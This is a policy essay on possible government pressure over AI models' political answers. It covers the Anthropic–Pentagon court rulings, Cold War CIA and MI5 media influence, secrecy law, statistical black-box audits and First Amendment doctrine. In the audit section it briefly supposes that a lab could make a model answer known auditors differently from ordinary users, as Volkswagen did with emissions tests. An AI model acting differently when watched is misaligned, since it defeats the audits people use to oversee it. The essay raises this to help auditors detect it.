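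On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). He considered balancing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's job.

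Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that exclusion from the supply chain was a serious penalty. But he rejected the company's speech claim because he saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion, according to the opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Katsas's main evidence was the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet throughout 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon took no action against it and gave it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons, and officials kept negotiating. They acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Katsas accepted that Hegseth's post contained some "pungent" insults, but he thought its substance was a complaint about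 how Anthropic did business.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Because of her conclusion about the statute, she did not need to decide the First Amendment question, so the vote on the speech claim was 2–0.

### Why the courts disagreed

| | Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
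|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| First ruling | Blocked the actions on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Reason officials acted | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
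| Result | Agencies no longer have to avoid Claude | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

The different laws explain part of the disagreement. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. An American supplier fits the 2018 act's wording more easily. But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority's reading of that act for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words gave a different picture of the threats it had in mind.

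The two courts also reviewed penalties of very different breadth. The D.C. Circuit considered whether the Pentagon could keep a product out of its own supply chain. Lin reviewed a ban across the whole government and an order that purported to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Courts usually give the government some latitude when it acts as a customer, as in the case of the rubbish haulier who criticised his county commissioners. Lin held that these measures went so far beyond a customer's decision that the government was using its power to govern. She added that Anthropic would win even under the test for contractors, which is more lenient towards the government.

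However, the rulings do conflict on motive. Hegseth approved both designations at about the same time, after the same quarrel, but one court found retaliation and the other did not. Both relied on the timing. Katsas emphasised that Anthropic's years of advocacy had brought no punishment until the talks failed. Lin emphasised that the company had kept the same two limits for years and nobody called it a security risk until the argument became public. The timing cannot establish the motive, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government's position in the same statement on 26 February.

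The courts also divided the burden of proof differently. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. But it also told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have prevented the government's action. If she was right, Anthropic's refusal of the term can't have been the whole reason for it.

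Lin is more persuasive about the government-wide ban, which a disagreement over military uses does not explain. She is also strong on the memo, in which officials gave hostility in the press as a formal reason for the designation. Katsas is more persuasive on the narrower question of whether the Pentagon would have dropped Claude from its own systems anyway, because Hegseth had already demanded the term from every AI supplier.

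The majority's approach to trust could matter more for political control than its account of this dispute. If nobody can fully inspect a model, its maker's attitude becomes part of the security assessment. If a lab's chief executive condemned a war, or its chatbot gave answers that embarrassed the Pentagon, officials could treat either as a sign that the company is hostile and might corrupt its next model. They would not need to mention the chatbot's answers, and a court that deferred to their judgement of risk might never consider their motive.

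Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He noted that in three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The section 4713 designation has remained in force since March.

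### What resistance cost

Anthropic kept its two limits, which is evidence that a large lab can defy the Pentagon and survive, but it needed a quick injunction to do so. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military.

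Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared treatment similar to Anthropic's, without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. These fears came from people who wanted Anthropic to win, and they don't show that any company changed a model. But anticipatory compliance would begin with this kind of fear, and a smaller lab might not be able to afford to wait for a judgment.

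### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June action affected the public more directly. The Commerce Department's export-control order covered only foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

Fable 5 came back 18 days later, after the negotiations over its classifiers that Leicht described. Anthropic had added new filters. This seems to be the clearest American case so far of a security power changing how a commercial model responds to the public.

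As far as anyone has reported, the change concerned safety, and nothing suggests that officials asked about Claude's political answers. But the negotiations were private and, according to Anthropic, the order gave no detailed reasons, so outsiders must rely on accounts from people involved. If an official had also asked for gentler answers about the government, users would have seen only that the model was available again.

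Anthropic behaved differently in the two disputes. It could fight the Pentagon for months because Lin's injunction protected most of its business. In June, the government's order took Anthropic's newest models away from every customer, and a negotiated change to the product brought Fable 5 back.

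## How did Cold War intelligence agencies influence private media?

During the Cold War, American and British intelligence agencies secretly influenced magazines, student groups and broadcasters in their own and allied democracies. Investigators and historians have since made many of the files public. The agencies mostly paid people who already agreed with them or kept out people who did not, and seldom told anyone what to say.

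### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

Around 1950, the Soviet Union was trying to win over Western writers and artists with peace conferences and cultural propaganda. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), America's foreign intelligence service, responded by backing the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an organisation of anti-communist intellectuals that began with a conference in West Berlin in June 1950. The Congress ran conferences, festivals and more than 20 magazines from Paris. The most successful magazine was Encounter, a London monthly launched in October 1953 and edited by the English poet Stephen Spender and the American essayist Irving Kristol.

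The CIA sent the money through private foundations, chiefly the Farfield Foundation, headed by a rich man named Julius Fleischmann. According to the CIA's internal history, Encounter lost about $40,000 a year, and Kristol later said he had thought Fleischmann and his fellow trustees could easily cover the loss. The British government secretly contributed a smaller sum, according to Frances Stonor Saunders in the New Statesman (1999).

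The Congress's administrative secretary, Michael Josselson, was a CIA agent. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), the full version of that internal history, describes the Congress as largely his creation. Josselson let it criticise the United States because he thought this would make it more credible. In 1953 it asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who faced execution for passing atomic secrets to Moscow, and it later protested against segregation in Alabama.

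Josselson's tolerance had limits. The Congress's American branch quarrelled publicly over Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists, and CIA officers feared that McCarthy would retaliate and expose them. In 1954 Josselson and a senior officer agreed that the branch had become too controversial, and the agency later stopped funding it. Josselson also told the Congress's magazines not to reprint anything from the conservative National Review, according to Phillips (1990).

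### Who knew, and how the secret came out

CIA officers told a few people about the agency's funding, including Sidney Hook, the philosopher who led the American branch, and others guessed. *When Giants Walked the Land*, a press review in the CIA's files, reports that the critic Diana Trilling, who sat on the branch's board, wrote that everyone there seemed aware that the government was probably paying. Norman Podhoretz, who sought an editor's job at Encounter in 1958, dismissed the rumours as a romantic fantasy, but admitted that he might have taken the job even if he had known. In 1963 and 1964, Spender demanded answers about secret donors. His biographer concluded that he knew nothing of the CIA's role.

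In April 1966 the New York Times linked the Congress and Encounter to the CIA, though Encounter had left the Congress in 1964, according to the CIA history. The agency cut its ties that September, and the Ford Foundation took over the funding. In February 1967 Ramparts magazine exposed the CIA's funding of a student organisation, and other reporters traced money from the same foundations to the Congress.

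That May, Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division responsible, wrote that one of its agents had become an editor of Encounter. No public evidence has established who this was. Spender resigned in protest. Ugandan authorities jailed the editor of another magazine linked to the Congress, calling him a CIA agent.

The student organisation was the National Student Association, a federation of American student governments. From the early 1950s the CIA paid most of the association's budget so that it could compete with communist student groups abroad. Only a small circle of the association's officers knew about the funding. The agency rarely intervened in the association's political debates, and one former officer said the students had thought they were running the CIA. But Warner argues that a secret subsidy changes even an existing organisation by bringing its interests closer to its sponsor's.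 The money gave the association an international role it might never have developed.

The association's president, Philip Sherburne, wanted to end the relationship, and in March 1966 he explained it to a frustrated fundraiser, Michael Wood. The secret got out after Wood lost his job and took a 50-page memo to Ramparts.

Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to communist Eastern Europe, also posed as a private organisation while the CIA funded it. After the Ramparts story, President Johnson adopted a policy against covert funding of American educational and voluntary groups. The CIA gave the station enough money in advance to keep operating past the policy's deadline. The station later moved to open government funding under a public board, and American international broadcasters eventually gained some legal protection from political interference.

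### What the CIA did with journalists

The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, reported in 1976 that the CIA had covert relationships with about 50 American journalists or media employees and paid about half of them. The largest group consisted of freelancers, part-time correspondents, propaganda writers and agents working under cover at publishing houses abroad. The committee found only two remaining cases of paid agents on the staff of general-circulation news organisations. More than a dozen American news organisations and publishers had provided cover for CIA agents overseas, a few unknowingly.

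The CIA had also produced, subsidised or sponsored well over 1,000 books by the end of 1967, about a quarter of them in English. Often the author did not know of the agency's role. In other cases an officer supplied material and checked the manuscript at every stage. This was much closer to direct control than anything documented at Encounter.

These operations targeted foreigners, but some of the propaganda reached Americans, an effect the CIA called "fallout". More than 30 American newspapers subscribed to a European news service that the CIA owned, though the agency warned a senior official at the major dailies. A writer under CIA contract reviewed one of the agency's books in the New York Times. In 1967 a senior official banned the CIA from publishing in the United States but called fallout from foreign publications "inevitable and consequently permissible".

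Later rules had similar gaps. In 1973 the CIA adopted a general policy of no longer secretly using staff of influential American publications. In February 1976 it renounced paid or contractual relationships with correspondents accredited by American news organisations. The 1976 rule did not cover freelancers, unaccredited employees or unpaid contacts, and the CIA expected to end fewer than half of its roughly 50 media relationships. A 1996 law restricts the use of accredited American journalists as intelligence sources, but the president or the intelligence director can waive it for an overriding national security interest.

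The committee's numbers may be too low, because the CIA withheld the names and the committee had to work from summaries of the relationships. The National Security Archive's *Church Committee Faced White House Attempts to Curb CIA Probe* documents official efforts to restrict the committee's evidence. Bernstein (1977), in *The CIA and the Media*, wrote that more than 400 American journalists had carried out assignments for the agency over 25 years, and accused the committee of a cover-up. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, since the committee's covers only relationships in early 1976.

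The Church Committee's chapter on the media describes many separate CIA relationships with different purposes, including cover and the collection of intelligence. These were serious, but they do not show that the agency centrally controlled what American newspapers printed. Many popular accounts nonetheless describe "Operation Mockingbird" as a single CIA programme that controlled the American news. The name spread through a 1979 biography of the Washington Post's publisher. Declassified CIA papers do mention a Project Mockingbird, but it was a 1963 wiretap on two Washington newspaper columnists whose sources the agency wanted to identify.

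### Did the money control Encounter?

In *Who Paid the Piper?*, Saunders argues that the CIA used intellectuals for its own strategic ends and that its money set the limits of dissent. She writes that intelligence officers and Josselson agreed in 1952 on how to monitor and guide the future magazine's content and, "in extremis", control it.

Peter Coleman, who studied the Congress's own papers for *The Liberal Conspiracy*, found that its executive committee only occasionally debated *Encounter* and generally supported it. Hugh Wilford, in *The CIA, the British Left and the Cold War*, stresses that editors and writers used the agency's money to pursue their own aims. Harding, in *Our greatest asset*, mostly agrees with Coleman and Wilford. The archives show only two occasions when Josselson stopped *Encounter* from printing something, and Harding doubts that Philip Larkin's poems or an article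 on upper-class English vocabulary were Cold War tactics.

One of those two occasions helps test both views. In early 1958 the critic Dwight Macdonald, who had just spent a year working at Encounter, sent it an essay calling Americans an unhappy people without style. Macdonald wrote in *America! America!* that the editors accepted it, rejected it about a month later, accepted it again almost at once, and finally rejected it six weeks later. The Congress's Paris office had found it exaggerated, one-sided and in bad taste, and feared that American foundations might stop giving money.

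This supports Saunders, because worry about the funders helped keep a criticism of America out of the magazine without anyone in Washington needing to order it. Macdonald blamed the foundations, apparently unaware that the CIA was behind them.

Other details support Coleman and Wilford. The editors accepted the essay twice, and people in the Paris office saw it only because one of the editors thought a colleague there would enjoy it. Macdonald called such intervention "extremely rare" and could recall no similar pressure during his year in London. The Congress's Italian magazine, which depended on the same backers, later printed the essay. An editor with no secret funding might also have found the essay exaggerated.

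The small number of rejected articles is weaker evidence of independence than Harding suggests, because the editors and writers had already been selected, and an editor who shares a sponsor's views rarely needs correcting. In 1955 Josselson told Kristol that Encounter was the weakest of the Congress's publications. Melvin Lasky, who succeeded Kristol in 1958, reported directly to Josselson. The critic Frank Kermode, who edited the magazine with Lasky in the 1960s, wrote that Lasky was nobody's simple mouthpiece, and that his politics resembled the State Department's because he thought it had mostly got things right.

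Some readers noticed the result without knowing its cause. In 1963 the Irish writer Conor Cruise O'Brien complained that Encounter published truths that embarrassed the Soviet Union but softened those that embarrassed the United States. Harding thinks O'Brien ignored how much of the magazine covered literature and the arts, but a magazine can be open-minded about those subjects and still avoid certain topics in foreign policy.

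Saunders therefore seems to overstate the CIA's control of individual articles, while her critics understate its influence over who got a platform. As Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus* argues, the agency promoted and manipulated opinions that already existed on the left rather than inventing them. Without the CIA, many of these writers would still have opposed communism, but with less money, fewer readers and more competition from people who disagreed with them.

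### MI5 and the BBC

MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, secretly vetted job applicants at the BBC, the public broadcaster. Using the BBC's own records, Reynolds found in *The vetting files* that the practice became formal in 1935 and continued in a reduced form into the 1990s. At one stage it covered 6,300 posts, almost a third of the workforce, according to The Washington Times (2006).

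A BBC board first chose a candidate and one or two alternatives, then told them only "formalities" remained. MI5 checked the names and put anyone it had doubts about into one of three categories. Category A meant the BBC should not employ the person in a job with a "direct opportunity to influence broadcast material" for subversive purposes. The BBC almost always followed this advice, but it had more discretion over people in the other two categories.

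If the first choice failed, the board moved on to the next without telling the rejected candidate why. Association alone could be enough to fail someone. Tom Archer, a freelancer in Bristol, failed to get staff jobs from 1979 because a close relative had allegedly joined the Socialist Workers Party. The BBC initially refused the journalist Isabel Hilton a job in 1976, apparently because she belonged to a university China society alongside a communist. A BBC official later told her it had been a mistake.

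The BBC was partly responsible for the political vetting of its staff. In the 1960s MI5 wanted to check fewer people, but the BBC's director general, Hugh Greene, resisted because he feared infiltration. MI5 insisted on secrecy, and BBC officials denied for decades that the system existed. The Observer newspaper exposed it in August 1985, and the BBC announced large cuts to the vetting that October.

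Some of the security reasons for the checks were sound. A saboteur could have taken the network off the air in wartime, and an employee of the BBC's Burmese section later passed dissidents' names to the Burmese embassy. But the checks missed Guy Burgess, a Soviet spy who worked for the BBC during the Second World War.

Nobody has measured how vetting affected programmes. In 1979 a senior official, Hugh Pierce, reported that it had excluded only 22 people out of thousands over two years. He doubted they could have done much damage, since editors would have noticed any bias. His report suggests that the effect on programmes may have been small, but it also undermines the reason for checking so many people. Because MI5 judged candidates' politics, vetting could narrow the range of views among programme makers even though MI5 gave no instructions about any programme.

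Security checks at an AI lab could have a similar effect. A lab has good reason to check whether an engineer with access to its model weights is working for a foreign state. But if officials also vetted the people who write its model specification, and counted lawful political activity against them, the model's answers might change even if nobody discussed any particular answer. An overseer with a say in choosing the head of the team that writes the specification could have even more influence.

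### How far the comparison goes

The CIA and MI5 ran covert programmes, whereas a law on AI oversight would name the overseer and could define its powers. Reporters and legislators would at least know which body to question, though secrecy rules might still hide particular requests. The magazine Encounter also depended on its sponsor's money to cover its losses, while a large AI lab earns its own revenue but may need the government's cooperation to release a model.

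The CIA's link to the Congress for Cultural Freedom stayed largely hidden for about 16 years, and the BBC's vetting of job candidates for about 50, even though many people suspected the truth. Those who benefited had little reason to ask questions, and rejected candidates often could not prove what had happened.

O'Brien could criticise Encounter's politics before the exposure because every reader received the same magazine and could look through back issues, whereas chatbot users see only their own conversations. He concluded in 1980 that democratic governments' covert efforts had never controlled more than a small part of the Western press. But only a few companies make the leading AI models, so an official who influenced even one of them could reach a much larger share of the public than Encounter did with its circulation of a little over 30,000.

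## Would the public know if overseers pressed for a viewpoint?

If an overseer pressed an AI lab to change its model's political answers, the public probably wouldn't learn of it soon. Officials could use several kinds of secrecy that exist mainly to protect trade secrets, intelligence methods and investigations. Outsiders could test the model's answers, but this would not reveal a conversation between an official and an executive.

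### The secrecy rules

The law on foreign-investment reviews bars the government from publishing what companies file and exempts the filings from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. These protections mostly benefit the companies, whose filings include plans that competitors would like to see. A company can still discuss its own deal, unless it has promised confidentiality in a mitigation agreement.

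Officials can classify information if they reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. A 2009 executive order forbids them from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But the official who makes an improper request might also be the one who classifies it, and people who cannot read a document will struggle to show that it was wrongly classified.

A security director would need a clearance to see threat intelligence, and people with clearances sign a lifelong promise not to disclose classified information. The standard form preserves their right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but not to a newspaper. Officials can also withdraw a clearance, and courts rarely review that decision. The penalties for talking can be severe even when no secret gets out. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book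 that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without submitting it for review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

Gag orders are stricter still. The FBI can demand customer records from a phone or internet company by sending a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval. It can forbid the company to disclose the letter if an official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. Since 2015, a company that objects can make the government defend the gag in court. No official could lawfully use such a letter to change a chatbot's answers, because the law covers only records. To keep pressure over those answers secret, an overseer would have to rely on classification or a contract, unless Congress put a similar gag into a law on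 AI oversight.

### Twitter's lawsuit

In 2014 Twitter wanted to publish exactly how many national security letters and surveillance court orders it had received in the second half of 2013. The government let companies report only broad ranges, such as 0 to 249. The FBI told Twitter that the exact figures were classified, and the company sued that October.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the government in *Twitter v. Garland* in March 2023. It applied strict scrutiny, a test the government usually fails. But the judges read classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see, and concluded that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out how heavily the government was watching particular services. They also held that the government did not have to follow the rule for film censorship boards, which must go to court quickly to defend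 each ban. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, when the figures were ten years old.

A lab that wanted to reveal a political request would have a better argument than Twitter had. Targets can learn something about the government's reach from a count of surveillance orders, but a request for gentler answers about the president reveals no intelligence method. The lab might still have to argue against evidence it could not see. It would also need patience, because Twitter's case lasted more than eight years. And the FBI could not delay Twitter's next product, whereas a lab's overseers might be able to delay the lab's.

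### Why secrecy defeats lawsuits

People outside the company would have trouble getting a court to hear their case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke to people American agencies might plausibly watch, and some had started flying overseas to meet their contacts in person.

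The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Justice Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a series of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law rather than another power, win the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and catch the plaintiffs' conversations among them. The cost of the flights did not count, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they cannot prove.

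A chatbot user would similarly have to prove that an official made a request on this subject, that the lab complied, and that the change affected the answer the user received. In *Murthy*, the Supreme Court later required much the same link between officials and the restriction of particular posts. Only the official and the lab would know about the request. The user could not easily sue to find out, because a court usually requires a plausible account of the injury before it makes the other side hand over documents.

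The government had assured the justices in *Clapper* that criminal defendants would learn if prosecutors used evidence from the programme, so somebody would be able to challenge it. But prosecutors had not been telling defendants, and the Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013, after its solicitor general discovered this. Just over three months after the ruling, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, began leaking agency documents. One leaked court order showed that Verizon was giving the agency its customers' call records. That gave the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, the proof of injury that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had lacked, and in 2015 an appeals court held that it had standing to challenge this separate programme, which Congress had never authorised.

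Even a plaintiff with standing may be left without evidence, because the state secrets privilege lets the government keep it out of a lawsuit if disclosure would be reasonably likely to harm national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began with the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal without reading the report. A daughter of one of the men found the declassified report in 2000. It described mechanical faults and crew mistakes, and said almost nothing about the secret equipment. A later court still refused to reopen the case, because details of the bomber itself might have been sensitive in the 1950s.

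An official would find it hard to claim the state secrets privilege for a request about a chatbot's politics, but easier if the request was in a document that also contained test results.

### What the government has withheld in 2026

Nobody has reported an official using these rules to hide a political request to an AI lab. But the administration has kept much of its model testing out of public view, and some of its reasons are better than others.

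The government has a good reason to classify the benchmark in the June order, the tests used to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. But Hickok objects to the lack of any check on the secret process. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role.

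The case for hiding the framework, which sets out how companies take part, is weaker. The White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

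The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to make the government disclose the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government produced 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

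On 30 October the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found under a narrower version of the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of these records, which includes the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could see a model early. The government said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. That is a fair reason to protect the names, because thieves could use them to learn who holds an unreleased model that is good at hacking.

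The government also invoked national security for the framework itself. The order calls for nondisclosure requirements, but the Federal Register text applies them to the government's access to a developer's model, so they seem meant largely to protect the developer. The framework may contain nothing political, but it might determine what changes officials may ask a lab to make and whether the lab may tell anyone. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims by early November.

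### CAISI's halted reports

In June, officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Concern was growing at the time that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A detailed report on a model's abilities could help someone do either, though a short summary carries much less risk. CNN reported that CAISI was told to stop communicating with the public and not to meet even with other agencies.

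Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked two White House officials on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical, but argued that published findings help other researchers and show businesses which Chinese models to avoid.

The halt was only partial. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published an assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained about this to the commerce secretary in August, pointing out that under Trump's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such findings where appropriate (Khanna, 2026).

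When CAISI published its scores for models' agreement with Communist Party talking points, outsiders could see that it was testing Chinese models. It no longer publishes those scores, so if it still runs such tests, outsiders can't check which models it scores. Nobody has reported that it has scored an American one.

CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Still, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave a good argument for openness when he renamed the unit in 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

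### CAISSI's reporting line

The unit, now called CAISSI, has also moved closer to the president's staff. In October the administration planned to transfer three of the unit's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, said they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the unit. A White House official said the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

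On 8 November the Associated Press published the two former officials' account that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, carried by ABC News, some people think the change could bring more prominence and perhaps more money to the unit, which has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics worry that the executive branch could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or that the unit's findings could be muted to suit the technology industry.

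Neither worry is about a chatbot's opinions. But an informal reporting line would make a political request harder to trace, because a White House aide could make it in conversation and a tester could pass it to the lab as a technical concern. Outsiders could still learn about some records after the move, since both men's offices are defendants in Protect Democracy's suit and had to list the records they were withholding, but such a list could not include a conversation that nobody wrote down.

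### What an outside audit can detect

Outsiders can question a chatbot without anyone's permission. In a black-box audit, like Kröger and Barkett's test, they ask a model the same questions before and after an update and compare the answers. Some of the questions should be matched, such as the same request about the American president and about a foreign leader. Auditors ask each question many times, because a model's answers vary, and keep the wording and settings the same in every round.

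Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests to criticise the president, and an update raises this to 10%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the change. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The first bracket reflects the chosen error rates, and the second reflects how much refusal counts vary by chance. With about 430 answers from each version, the auditor would expect roughly 22 refusals before the update and 43 after. With only 100 answers from each, the audit would catch the change about a quarter of the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take more than 8,000 answers from each version.

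An auditor who watched 200 subjects this way would get about ten false alarms in every round. A threshold strict enough to keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5% would require about 1,100 answers on each subject, or some 220,000 from each version. The questioning can be automated, but a small research group might not be able to pay for it after every update.

The formula also treats each answer as separate evidence, an assumption that caused false alarms in the study of TikTok's hourly view counts. Asking one question 430 times shows only whether the model changed on that question. An auditor needs many different questions to draw a conclusion about a whole subject.

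Asking matched questions, such as the same question about different leaders, helps narrow down why a model's answers changed. If refusals rise equally for every world leader, the model has probably become more cautious in general. If they rise only for the American president, the change looks more political. Comparing languages can show whether a change affects everyone or mainly one country's users. If the company's app changes but the version it sells to software developers stays the same, the cause is more likely to be the app's system prompt or an output filter than the model itself.

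The auditor has to start testing before the change, because companies withdraw old versions. A lab could also in principle give known auditors different answers from everyone else, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleaner during them. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and varying their questions, though varying the questions makes two rounds of testing harder to compare.

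### From a changed answer to its cause

Suppose an audit finds that a model's refusals to criticise the president have doubled, while its refusals about other leaders have not changed. An official might have asked for this, or the lab might have tightened a rule after someone threatened the president, and the model's answers would look the same either way.

Timing is weak evidence of pressure. If three rival labs changed their models' answers on the same subject in the same month, they were probably responding to the same thing, but that might have been a news event. An auditor would have to know that the labs had met with overseers to connect the change to a meeting, and nobody has to disclose such a meeting unless the law requires a record of it.

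An audit is therefore most useful for showing other people where to look. Earlier pressure became public mostly when an insider talked or someone with legal power demanded documents. A fundraiser exposed the CIA's payments to the student association, a shareholder's lawsuit revealed Intel's board minutes, and a congressional committee obtained Facebook's emails.

A leak could reveal pressure from overseers, but leaks are less likely when few people know. As of 2026, much of what the public knows about the testing framework, including its definition of a covered model, came from unnamed people who told Axios about meetings at the White House. Several companies had sent people to those meetings, so many people could have talked. If one official spoke privately to one executive, only two people might know, and both would have reason to keep quiet.

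## Would the First Amendment stop a government director?

Even if a leak proved that a government director had persuaded a lab to soften its chatbot's answers about the president, a user who sued could still lose. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a private company may slant its chatbot without violating anyone's right to free speech. The user would first have to show state action, meaning that the company's conduct legally counts as the government's.

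A user could try to show that the company is part of the government, in which case the Constitution would apply to everything it does. If that failed, the user could accept that the company is private but argue that the government was responsible for this particular change.

### When a company is part of the government

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, an artist, rented a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a work attacking the Coors brewing family's support for right-wing causes. Amtrak, the passenger railway, rejected the work because it was political. Under its founding law, Amtrak was not a government agency, and Lebron had accepted in the lower courts that the company was private.

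Eight of the nine justices nevertheless decided that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. At Amtrak, the president and the transportation secretary chose eight of the nine directors, and those eight chose the ninth. Scalia thought that governments could otherwise escape the Constitution by setting up companies. Louisiana, for example, could bring back segregated trains by running them through a state-owned railway.

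Scalia contrasted Amtrak with Comsat, a satellite company that Congress set up in the 1960s. The president named only three of Comsat's 15 directors, and private shareholders controlled the board. He also distinguished Amtrak from companies the government controls only temporarily, as it might after acquiring a private company's shares.

Lebron never got to display his ad on the billboard. The Supreme Court had decided only that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, and an appeals court then held that Amtrak could keep all political advertising off that billboard.

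### Thirteen years of temporary control

The government has had far more control over the company Fannie Mae than anyone has proposed for an AI lab. Congress created Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from banks. When the housing market collapsed in 2008, a federal agency took it over as conservator, a role that involves running a troubled company until it recovers or closes. The agency acquired all the powers of Fannie Mae's shareholders, directors and officers, and the Treasury got the right to buy 79.9% of the company's common stock.

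Caroline Herron, a contractor on a programme to help struggling homeowners, said Fannie Mae had ended her work because she criticised its waste of public money. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that she had no First Amendment claim because the company was still private. The court admitted that her argument had some appeal, but it considered the government's control as conservator temporary, even with no end date, because a conservator's job is to restore a company to health. An engineer who lost a job at a lab under temporary federal control for refusing to slant a model would probably get the same answer.

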